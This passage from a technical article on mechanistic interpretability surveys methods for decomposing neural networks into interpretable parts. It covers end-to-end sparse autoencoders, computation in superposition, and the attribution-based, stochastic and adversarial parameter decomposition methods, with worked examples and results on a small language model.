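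The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but most of the others had no clear meaning, and PCA did about as well. The researchers could remove 80–95% of the interactions in either basis if they allowed the loss to rise by 0.1, a large increase, but the remaining interactions were still too dense to interpret. Results on a much smaller language model were somewhat better, but the researchers did not think a similar gain on GPT-2 would be enough.

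The researchers suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, in which case no ordinary basis could represent them all. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The LIB also relies on the assumption that one fixed rotation suits all inputs, and the researchers had only guessed that their way of combining the Jacobians would give the sparsest interactions.

### Training SAEs on the output

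Some of the same researchers at Apollo also kept the overcomplete dictionary but changed its training objective. An ordinary SAE can use latents to represent details of the activations that hardly affect the network's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore inserted the SAE's output into the network, ran the remaining layers without changing their weights, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. Their end-to-end SAE is trained to minimise the difference between the two sets of predictions plus a sparsity penalty, with no term for reconstructing the activations.

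But a network could reach the same predictions through different computations. To discourage this, they also trained a version that has to match the original activations in all the later layers. The table compares three SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, chosen because they damaged its predictions by similar amounts.

| What the SAE has to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
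|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new versions needed far fewer active latents, which is good evidence that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity for things that matter little to the output. Descriptions of the third version's latents were at least as accurate as those of the ordinary SAE's. The main drawback was that training took two to three and a half times as long.

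More seriously, the version that matched only the output produced activations in later layers that were very different from the original network's, and two runs with different random seeds learned quite different features. Apparently, many dictionaries can produce the right output through computations that the network does not normally use. Matching the later activations as well largely fixed both problems, but the layers after the SAE remained unexplained.

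### Computing more than there are neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* had shown how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but not how it could compute with them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, credit Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni with raising this question and partly answering it. Those three showed how one layer can compute many ANDs at once, where an AND checks whether all the inputs in a given set are on.

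A small example with eight inputs, each either 0 or 1, shows how this is possible. The inputs form 28 pairs, and the aim is to detect any pair whose members are both 1, using only 14 neurons. Each neuron reads a group of four inputs, and the 14 groups can be chosen so that any two inputs share exactly three groups and any three inputs share exactly one. Each neuron adds up the inputs in its group, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

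To check whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on, average the three neurons that read both. If only inputs 1 and 2 are on, all three neurons give 1, so the average is 1. If only inputs 1 and 3 are on, only the neuron that reads inputs 1, 2 and 3 responds, so the average is 1/3. Subtracting 2/3 and applying another ReLU removes this false signal. The scheme gives the right answer for every pair when at most three inputs are on. With four on, some pairs that should give zero also average 1 and pass the threshold.

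Each neuron responds to six pairs, so it is polysemantic, and rotating the activations would not change that. Each of the 28 pairs activates a different set of three neurons, so each has its own direction in the 14-dimensional space. An orthogonal basis has only 14 directions, too few for each pair to have its own. This limit would apply to the SVD and the LIB whichever directions they used.

Larger networks can gain more. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that a network d neurons wide can imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, if few of the circuit's values are on at once. By that formula, a network 10,000 neurons wide could imitate a circuit a million wide. Some of the network's layers have to correct errors so that interference doesn't build up.

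Bushnaq and Mendel's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) extended the idea from ANDs to whole networks. A large network that contains T small ones with n weights each, only k of which are in use on any input, needs about k·T·n weights, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For example, a network with a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 neurons per layer can hold about 4,000 small networks with 10 dimensions and 10 neurons per layer, if ten are in use at a time. Only 400 would fit if each needed its own neurons.

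The construction gives each small network its own random set of directions in the residual stream. These sets overlap slightly, so an active small network leaks into the inputs of the others. The small networks also share neurons. To limit the resulting errors, the large network keeps several copies of each small neuron and averages them. In wide networks, the leakage is the main limit on how many small networks fit.

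The calculations in the first version were partly wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) explains that errors in the original construction would grow too much over several layers, and corrects it. *Rotations in Superposition* then tested the corrected construction by setting a network's weights by hand. It worked while T(d/D)² was below about 0.004, where T is the number of small networks, d is their width and D is the width of the large network. Superposition requires T·d to be larger than D, so both conditions hold only if the large network is more than about 250 times as wide as a small one. That left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

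These constructions show what a network could do, but they don't show what training produces. Bushnaq and Mendel warn that real networks probably don't work in exactly this way. The constructions also generally rely on most weights being close to zero. *Compressed Computation* (2025), however, reports dense circuits in a toy model of the AND problem.

The limit on the number of circuits is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the details of the construction. Specifying a circuit takes information, which the network can store only in its weights. There can therefore be more circuits than neurons, but together the circuits can't need more weights than the network has. Features may have to share directions in activation space even if the mechanisms that use them don't have to share directions in the much larger space of weights. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms in the weights.

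*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which grew directly out of the work on degeneracy. The method searches for directions in the weights that can be removed on some inputs but not on others, whereas the learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss over the whole dataset. Like end-to-end SAEs, it evaluates parts by their effect on the output, and it allows more parts than a layer has dimensions. Stochastic parameter decomposition replaced it later in 2025.

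## The case for decomposing weights instead of activations

Goodfire compares a network's weights to a program's source code and its activations to the values of the program's variables. An SAE analyzes only the activations. This criticism of SAEs comes from inside the field. Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three methods below, is best known for early research on SAEs, according to AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

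### Mechanisms as vectors of weights

One can treat all of a network's weights as a single vector. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* proposes that each mechanism is also a vector with one entry per weight. The network's own vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so the mechanisms should lie somewhere in between. A mechanism's vector can include weights from any number of neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, a single vector can contain all the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue, even though they might be scattered over several layers. Subtracting this vector from the network's weights should change the output on prompts that need the fact and leave it unchanged on others.

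Sharkey describes the idea as a sort of "model unmerging", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. One imagines that the network began as a giant mixture of experts, a network that runs only a few of its many specialised parts on each input. Decomposition tries to recover those parts from the merged weights.

Any selection of these vectors adds up to a set of weights that can run in the original architecture, with the original nonlinearities, which is not true of transcoders. For example, the neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which a transcoder could get wrong, has weights (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the input (2, 0), the part (1, 0) is enough. On (2, −1), both parts are needed, and together they give the correct answer of 1, where the transcoder gave 2. Removing parts can cause errors, but all the parts together add up to exactly the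 original network, so their output matches its output even on unfamiliar inputs.

The fixed total also limits feature splitting. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input unchanged, and the inputs are the five pentagon directions from the toy model of superposition. A transcoder can use five latents and activate one at a time, even though the layer does the same thing to every input. Rank-one pieces of the layer's weights can't do this because they have no nonlinearity. The layer's weight matrix is the identity, which can be written as the sum of five pieces that each read and write one pentagon direction with strength 0.4. When only the first feature is present, its own piece passes on 40% of it and the other four supply the remaining 60%, so the layer needs all five. Two pieces at right angles also sum to the identity, so a method that minimizes the number of necessary pieces should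 use only two.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* also proposes defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism that handled the two together. Mechanisms could also explain why the direction for Albert Einstein overlaps with the one for physics, since the network may apply its physics mechanisms to both. These ideas are still conjectures, and the definition is only as good as the method for finding mechanisms.

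Parameter decomposition assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights. The constructions for computing in superposition have this property, apart from small interference terms. In a discussion of *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, one of the researchers also mentions supporting observations from several other areas. Whether large trained networks have this property is an empirical question.

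Parameter decomposition looks for the shortest description of the weights a network uses on each input, in the hope that this will pick out the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that this is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, because several parts can feed into the same nonlinearity and interact there. Researchers still have to explain those interactions after finding the parts.

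### What a good decomposition must satisfy

The basic requirements are that:

- the components add up to the original weights;
- the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input;
- each component is simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank and that it spans few layers.

Any two of these criteria are easy to satisfy without learning anything about the network. The whole network, taken as one component, adds up to the original weights and is the only component used on any input, but it isn't simple. Single weights are simple and add up to the original network, but each input uses a huge number of them.

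The second requirement depends on what "needs" means. Removing all the supposedly unnecessary components at once and checking that the output stays the same is too weak a test, because the components may cancel each other out. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1, and someone writes it as the sum of 2, −2 and 1. Removing the 2 and the −2 together changes nothing, so the test would count both as unnecessary. But removing only the 2 leaves −1, and removing only the −2 leaves 3, so neither is unnecessary.

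The same trick can produce a worthless decomposition of a whole network. For each training input, we could make up a small component that gives the right output on that input, without looking inside the original network. We could then add one last component, equal to the original weights minus all the others. The components would add up exactly to the original weights, and each training input would need only one of them. But the decomposition would be a lookup table, and we couldn't use it to predict what the network will do on a new input.

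Parameter decomposition therefore uses a stricter criterion, under which removing any combination of the unnecessary components, wholly or in part, must not change the output. By this criterion, the 2, the −2 and the 1 are all important, so the split has three important parts when one would be enough. The lookup table also fails, because removing the last component but keeping some of the made-up ones leaves nothing to cancel them.

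The criterion also allows explanations of different inputs to be combined. Suppose one input needs the components in set A and another needs those in set B. A network made from both sets must still work on each input, because it should be possible to keep or remove the components that input doesn't need freely. In principle, researchers could start with single prompts and build up to an account of the whole network. Under the weaker test, two explanations that work separately might interfere when combined.

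*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that a component can count as "important" on an input without the output strictly depending on it. Some networks can compensate for damage, so the output might survive the loss of a component that normally helps produce it.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025, was the first method built on these requirements. It starts with a number of random components, each with its own version of every weight matrix in the network, and trains them as follows:

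1. Add up all the components and penalise the squared difference between the total and the original weights.
2. Run the original network on an input x and compute the gradient of each output, which shows how that output would respond to a small change in each weight. Use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters. This estimate is the component's attribution.
3. Keep the components with the largest attributions, add them up and run the network with only those weights. Penalise any difference from the original output.
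4. Penalise the complexity of the components in use, by adding up the singular values of their matrices, each raised to a power p of at most 1.

The attribution of a component P is

A(x) = √( (1/d) Σ (∇f · P)² ),

where the sum runs over the network's d outputs and ∇f is the gradient of one output f with respect to the weights. The dot product estimates how much that output would change if P were removed. In step 4, a low value of p favours a component with one strong rank-one piece over one of the same overall size with several weaker pieces. In some experiments the chosen components also had to reproduce some of the network's intermediate activations, for the same reason as with end-to-end SAEs.

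The penalties approximate a description length in bits. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and each rank of an active component adds α bits. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so a name takes 10 bits, and α is also 10. Two rank-one components take 20 bits on an input that uses one of them and 40 on an input that uses both. Merged into a single rank-two component, they take 30 bits on any input that uses either. Merging therefore shortens the average description if more than half of the inputs that use either component use both. A larger α makes merging rarer, so the person who chooses α partly decides how finely to divide the network.

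The researchers tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, each feature has its own column of weights, and APD found one component for each. The SVD could have found at most two. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short.

A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate 100 functions, one for each input. Each function was x + ReLU(x), and each input was present only 1% of the time. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used the same neurons as the original network did for that function. The researchers then removed half of the components at random. The error usually rose only slightly if they kept the components for the inputs that were present, but it rose a lot if any of those were removed. This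 is decent evidence that the components were separate, though some also partly computed a second function. The researchers could not establish whether the network was computing in superposition.

APD gave similar results on a network with the 50 neurons divided between two layers. Its components spanned both layers, but more of them covered two functions. APD was also tested on a network built by hand to compute four trigonometric functions. It roughly separated the four in the reported run, but that run was picked from many, and small changes in the settings often ruined the result.

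The most serious reason for this fragility was that someone had to choose in advance how many components to keep per input. In the test with 100 functions, where an average of one input was present at a time, the researchers kept an average of 1.28 components, and APD spread some functions over several components. When they kept only one, more components represented two functions. Nobody knows the right number for a language model beforehand.

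The gradients were also a problem, because they describe only the effect of tiny changes to the weights, whereas ablation removes a part completely. An attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token may hardly respond to a small change but respond strongly to a large one. The complexity penalty made components too short, which conflicted with the requirement that they add up to the original weights.

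APD also needed a lot of memory, because every component was as large as the part of the network under study. The 50-neuron layer has 100,000 weights, and the researchers started with 130 components, for a total of about 13 million numbers. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights, the memory required grows with the square of the number of weights.

### Decomposing gradients

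Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, tried a variant that decomposes gradients instead of weights. For each input, they compute how a small change in each weight would move the network's output towards or away from a reference, which is the network's output for another, randomly chosen input. Their method, L3D, learns a set of low-rank directions in the weights so that a few of them can reconstruct each of these gradients.

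L3D also found the five mechanisms in the toy model of superposition, with a reconstruction error of 19%. In another test, a network with five hidden units computed weighted sums of ten inputs, so its circuits had to share weights. The directions L3D found matched the ten inputs, and the coefficients the researchers read from them agreed closely with those the network had learned to reproduce (r² = 0.92).

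They also decomposed one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. Many seemed easy to describe. For example, one mattered most where "you" followed "Thank". But the reconstruction error was 40%, and they judged the directions mainly by looking at examples.

L3D doesn't require its directions to add up to the network's weights. Moving the weights along a direction changes the network's behaviour on some inputs and not others, which is useful for editing, but the direction need not be a part that one can remove. L3D also relies more heavily on gradients than APD does. In a network that squared its inputs, moving the weights far along one direction also affected unrelated outputs, though much less than the intended one.

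### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published in June 2025, directly tests the effect of removing components instead of estimating it with gradients. It also replaces APD's large components with rank-one subcomponents of single weight matrices. These subcomponents are simple by construction, so SPD needs no complexity penalty. For the 50-neuron layer, SPD used 100 subcomponents for each of the two matrices. Each subcomponent is defined by 1,050 numbers, for a total of 210,000, compared with APD's 13 million.

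Each subcomponent has a causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the input. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can be removed completely on that input, 1 means it must stay unchanged, and 0.95 means it can shrink by up to 5%. Measuring g directly would take far too many ablations, so a very small neural network learns to predict it for each subcomponent. The network's only input is the dot product of the incoming activations with the direction that the subcomponent reads.

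In each training step, SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

which always lies between g and 1. It then runs the network with the masked weights. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictions together to minimise four quantities:

- the squared difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights;
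- the difference between the masked network's output and the original output;
- the same difference when only one layer at a time is masked, which is a less noisy measure;
- the sum of all the importances, each raised to a power p.

Without the last penalty, every importance could simply be 1, and nothing would ever be removed.

The split of 1 into 2, −2 and 1 shows how these work together. If the predicted importances are 0, 0 and 1, the masked weight is 2r₁ − 2r₂ + 1, which can be anything from −1 to 3. On an input of 1, the correct output is 1, and the average squared error is 2/3. Raising all three importances to 1 eliminates the error but makes the penalty 3. If the parts instead change to 0, 0 and 1, importances of 0, 0 and 1 give zero error and a penalty of only 1. Training therefore favors removing the cancelling pair.

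Splitting a useful subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, because removing either half would change the output and so both halves need an importance of about 1. In APD, the output error updates only the components chosen for an input. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is usually partly present, so training can correct a wrong prediction of its importance.

The table compares the two methods on the toy networks.

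| Test | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Length of parts relative to the true ones, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| The same, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Toy model with an added identity matrix | Failed | Found the expected parts |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons: matrix into the neurons | 100 parts | 100 parts |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons: matrix out of the neurons | 100 parts | One block of rank 50 |
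| 102 functions, 51 neurons in three layers | Struggled | Found the expected parts |

The identity-matrix test is the most informative because it checks the argument about feature splitting. The researchers took the network with five features and added a layer that copies its two-dimensional input. SPD again used five subcomponents for the features but only two for the identity matrix, although more were available. This confirms the argument for a very simple layer, but not for one with nonlinearities.

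Not all the mechanisms in this test were known in advance. Before running SPD, the researchers considered two answers plausible for the matrix out of the neurons: one part per function, as APD had found, or a single block that every function uses. SPD found the single block, which the researchers now think is right, and they attribute APD's result to a poor choice of how many components to keep. But SPD also split the matrix into roughly one part per function when the penalty on importance was too high. The researchers had grounds to reject that version, because its importances fell well below 1 and its outputs were less accurate. Such checks matter for larger networks, where there is no answer to compare with. Still, the researchers settled on an answer for this matrix only after running SPD, so this test isn't independent confirmation that SPD finds the right mechanisms.

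SPD has no basis for separating distinct mechanisms that are always active together. It groups the rank-50 block together, but the 50 subcomponents it uses for the block point in arbitrary directions because any split of the block has the same penalty. If the block contained several mechanisms, these subcomponents would not reliably correspond to them. In a discussion of the 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, one commenter acknowledges that many circuits in the same layer would be hard to tell apart if every token used all of them.

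Each SPD subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so finding a mechanism that spans several layers requires a further step that groups the subcomponents used together. In the toy networks, the researchers could do this from what they already knew, but grouping subcomponents in a language model would require an algorithm. The results for the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random seed, which is worrying in a method meant to avoid the arbitrariness of SAEs. SPD needs much less computing power than APD, but Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, still describe the amount needed for large models as vast.

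Random masks also test the any-combination criterion only approximately. With 100 unimportant subcomponents, the chance that one random draw leaves a particular ten below half strength and the other 90 above it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Training will almost certainly never sample that pattern, so it can miss a harmful combination that is specific enough. The 2026 version, which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model, therefore also searches for the masks that do the most damage.

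## Adversarial parameter decomposition of a language model

Late in 2025, Christensen and Smith adapted stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit from a toy model of induction, in which a transformer finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. They also applied SPD to part of GPT-2 Small. In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every layer of a small language model with a new version, adversarial parameter decomposition. They abbreviate it to VPD, with the V from "adversarial", because APD already stood for attribution-based parameter decomposition.

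The model, trained on a large public collection of text called the Pile, has four layers and 67 million weights. VPD decomposes about 28 million of these weights, which make up 24 matrices, six in each layer. It excludes the other 39 million, which only convert tokens into vectors and back.

### The five losses

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents uvᵀ, their causal importances g and the masks m = g + (1 − g)r. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

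| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | D(original output, masked output), with r random | 0.5 |
| Worst-case masks | The same, with r chosen to make D as large as possible | 0.5 |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ · log₂(1 + F), averaged over tokens | 0.0001 |
| Leftover | Average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model assigns probabilities P to the possible next tokens and the masked model assigns Q, then D is the sum of P·ln(P/Q) over those tokens, which is zero when P and Q are equal. The sums in the importance and frequency losses run over all subcomponents, and F is one subcomponent's total gᵖ over the current batch of text.

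The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, so small values are barely penalized and training runs smoothly. At p = 0.4, the same value adds 0.16, so the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

Δ is the part of each weight matrix left over after subtracting the subcomponents, W − Σuvᵀ. In VPD the subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to the original weights by definition, while SPD's subcomponents do so only approximately. The exact sum would be meaningless if the model's computation depended on Δ, which can have any rank and could in principle contain the whole matrix. VPD discourages this by fixing Δ's importance at 0, so the model has to work with any fraction of Δ removed, and by penalising Δ's size.

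### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks can hide a serious fault. Suppose that 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and that when fully present, 50 of them each raise a given output by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. With random masks, these changes nearly cancel, and the error is typically about 0.3. But a mask that fully keeps the 50 that raise the output and removes the rest gives an error of 5.

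VPD looks for such masks by gradient ascent. It computes how a small change in each r would affect the divergence, moves every r in the direction that increases it, and clips each r to between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the importances to reduce the divergence. When Bushnaq and colleagues left this search out of training, they could afterwards find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random ones.

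An unlimited search would be too strict. In the constructions for computing in superposition, each inactive circuit leaks a little noise, but the leaks mostly cancel and do no harm. A search tuned to a single input could keep only the leaks that push in the same direction, which would make every inactive circuit look important. To avoid this, VPD carries the values of r over from one batch of text to the next and improves them by only three steps each time. This mostly limits the search to faults that recur across many texts. The researchers don't fully know how much robustness a decomposition needs, and theirs withstands only a short search.

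Each test run masks a random selection of the 24 matrices, from just one to all of them. This replaces SPD's separate losses for masking everything and masking one layer at a time, and uses less compute.

The network that predicts the subcomponents' importances is much larger in VPD than in SPD. SPD used a tiny network for each subcomponent, which received only one number. VPD uses a single eight-layer transformer, which receives the inputs to all 24 matrices at every token in the text, including later tokens. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. The decomposed model runs without this transformer, but the transformer determines which subcomponents count as necessary on a new text. VPD therefore supplies the subcomponents and predicts which ones matter, but explaining why they matter still requires further analysis.

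### Why rank one is not simple enough

A rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated computations. Suppose circuit A reads the direction a, circuit B reads the direction b, and both write the direction u. Their matrices sum to uaᵀ + ubᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ, which also has rank one. The importance loss does not penalize merging them. If no token needs both circuits, the merged subcomponent is important exactly as often as the two separate ones combined, and if some tokens need both, merging lowers the loss.

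Bushnaq and colleagues cite a toy construction in which 64 rank-one circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and each group of eight circuits can merge into a single rank-one matrix in this way. They also saw signs of the problem in real decompositions. Some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed strongly along the read direction and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way.

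The frequency loss penalizes each use of a subcomponent slightly more if the subcomponent is used often. Suppose the merged subcomponent is fully important on 2,048 of the 32,768 tokens in a training batch. It adds about 2,048 × 11 = 22,528 to the sum, because log₂ 2,048 is 11. Two separate subcomponents that are each important on 1,024 tokens add only 2 × 1,024 × 10 = 20,480, so splitting gives a smaller sum. With the weights in the table above, merging still gives a lower loss if the two circuits coincide on more than about 140 tokens. The loss therefore separates circuits only if they are seldom needed on the same tokens.

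A theoretical argument also supports the logarithm. A small error in a subcomponent does harm on every token that uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent has to be specified more precisely. The number of bits this takes grows with the logarithm of its frequency. But the researchers arrived at the formula largely by trial and error, and they are not confident that it is the best one. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

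### What the decomposition contains

The researchers started VPD with 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were still in use at the end, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. At a typical token, 205 have an importance above zero. Stored as pairs of vectors, 205 subcomponents take up fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million weights. Starting with more subcomponents did not increase the number used.

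| Layer | In use | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The second layer has far fewer subcomponents than the others. Its MLP subcomponents also interact with each other unusually often, and the researchers think this may mean the layer's decomposition is "somewhat pathological". This matters because their main attention examples come from the same layer.

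SPD left open how to group subcomponents into components that span several matrices. VPD groups them with an algorithm that starts with each subcomponent on its own and merges pairs as long as this shortens the description. The description length has the same form as in attribution-based parameter decomposition. The algorithm uses only whether subcomponents are important at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens, such as induction circuits. The researchers seldom used the groups, because most single subcomponents were already easy to describe.

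### How well it reproduces the model

The usual measure of a language model's performance is its loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token). The original model's loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7%. The table shows the loss under different masks with only the subcomponents, without the leftovers. The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss.

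| Value of each mask | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Always 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between the importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

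When every mask is 1, all the subcomponents are fully present and only the leftover is missing. This raises the loss by just 0.01, but loss falls so slowly late in training that the increase corresponds to 18% of the compute. Random masks show the effect of a typical permitted ablation. A cutoff at 0 keeps only the 205 or so subcomponents that are supposed to matter, and higher cutoffs also drop some that matter partly. Setting each mask equal to the importance removes as much of every subcomponent as VPD allows.

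Removing the subcomponents with an importance of 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they still have some effect. Random masks raise the loss less because they keep, on average, half of each of these subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the figure of 2.94 by training on those masks directly. They chose not to because a lookup table of made-up components could pass that test too.

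They compare their results with the SAE for GPT-4, which recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced the activations at a single layer. VPD recovers 8–27% with all the layers decomposed at once. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because the percentage depends on how efficiently each model was trained, and GPT-4 is vastly larger than the model VPD decomposed.

### Comparison with transcoders

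The researchers also trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLP layers at once. There was no obvious way to compare the numbers of active parts, because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers while VPD needs subcomponents in two matrices for each MLP layer. They counted in three ways, including by the total number of active weights. By every count, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active parts.

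However, that test favors VPD, which is trained on the model's output, whereas transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations. The researchers therefore also trained transcoders on the output. This requires choosing whether each transcoder receives the original activations or ones that contain errors from the transcoders in earlier layers. One can also replace a single layer at a time. The table shows the increase in loss for ordinary transcoders and for VPD with every subcomponent of nonzero importance kept.

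| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's clear advantage disappears when the transcoders are tested in the way they were trained. With 16 active latents per layer and the original activations, for example, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the transcoders did very badly when the test changed. The choice of test would hardly matter if each transcoder had only learned to imitate its layer, but those trained with errors in their inputs had apparently also learned to compensate for the errors.

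This is good evidence that a replacement can have a low loss and still be unfaithful. It is weaker evidence that VPD is faithful, because VPD's random selections of masked matrices already expose it to conditions like those in all three tests. The comparison did not include transcoders trained on a mixture of conditions, which would have been the closest match.

The researchers used intruder detection to compare how easy the parts are to interpret. A language model is shown several texts that activate a part and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on activations and better than transcoders trained on the output, but only when importances below 0.1 were counted as zero. Without that cutoff, VPD scored much worse. The cutoff seems reasonable because it raises the loss only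 from 2.94 to 2.95, but the need for it means that many of the weak importances follow no clear pattern.

Intruder detection tests whether a part responds to a coherent set of texts, not what the part does. The earlier work on SAEs showed that latents from random networks can also get good description scores, so changing the weights is a more direct test. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, fine-tuning worked better once it was restricted to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. Both are single examples, but they suggest at least some of the descriptions are useful.

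### Splitting attention into pairs

VPD decomposes attention matrices in the same way as other weight matrices, so it can help explain why a head attends to a particular token, whereas analyses based on transcoders take the attention pattern as given.

Let x be the activations at the current token and y the activations at an earlier one. The head's attention score is the dot product of the query and key vectors:

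score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

Suppose that query subcomponent i reads the direction vᵢ and writes uᵢ, and that key subcomponent j reads tⱼ and writes sⱼ. Ignoring the small leftovers, the query vector is the sum of (vᵢ · x)uᵢ over all i, and the key vector is the sum of (tⱼ · y)sⱼ over all j. Multiplying out the dot product gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ · x)(uᵢ · sⱼ)(tⱼ · y)

Each term comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. It is large only if the current token contains what the query subcomponent reads, the earlier token contains what the key subcomponent reads, and the two write in matching directions. The second attention layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so each head's score is a sum of 720 terms, most of which are small.

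A subcomponent reads the same direction for all six heads but writes a separate block of 128 numbers for each, so the middle factor can differ between heads. If vᵢ · x is 2, tⱼ · y is 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.1 in another, the pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 0.6 in the second. Each head then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. An extra 3 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 20, while an extra 0.6 multiplies it by about 1.8.

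The model also accounts for distance by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The middle factor becomes uᵢ · R(τ)sⱼ, where R(τ) is the rotation for two tokens τ places apart, so the same pair (i, j) can raise the score for nearby tokens and lower it for distant ones.

To see what a pair can do in general, Bushnaq and colleagues plot the formula's middle factor against distance, scaled by the lengths of the read directions. This needs almost no data, only the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. They also calculate the full term for particular texts to see what the pair contributes there. The terms add up to the score but not to the attention, because the softmax normalizes scores across tokens. A pair that adds the same amount to every token's score therefore doesn't change the attention.

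### Looking back one token

Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, one head in the second layer gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, and several other heads in that layer also give it a substantial share.

The two largest subcomponents in the layer's query and key matrices, query 316 and key 329, are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their interaction is strong for tokens a few places back and weak or negative for distant ones. This pattern appears in several heads, not only in the one that attends most to the previous token.

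The researchers checked this by ablation. Removing query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. On individual texts, removing only this pair's term had the same effect as removing query 316. This is strong evidence that most of the previous-token behaviour comes from one pair of rank-one pieces spread over several heads. A head-by-head analysis would have described the same mechanism several times.

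It is less clear why the model uses several heads for this. The researchers compared what the heads copy and found that the heads read from largely different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, or slightly less. Each head can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads together may be able to copy more of the previous token's information. The differences from the random baseline were small, and the researchers consider the evidence weak.

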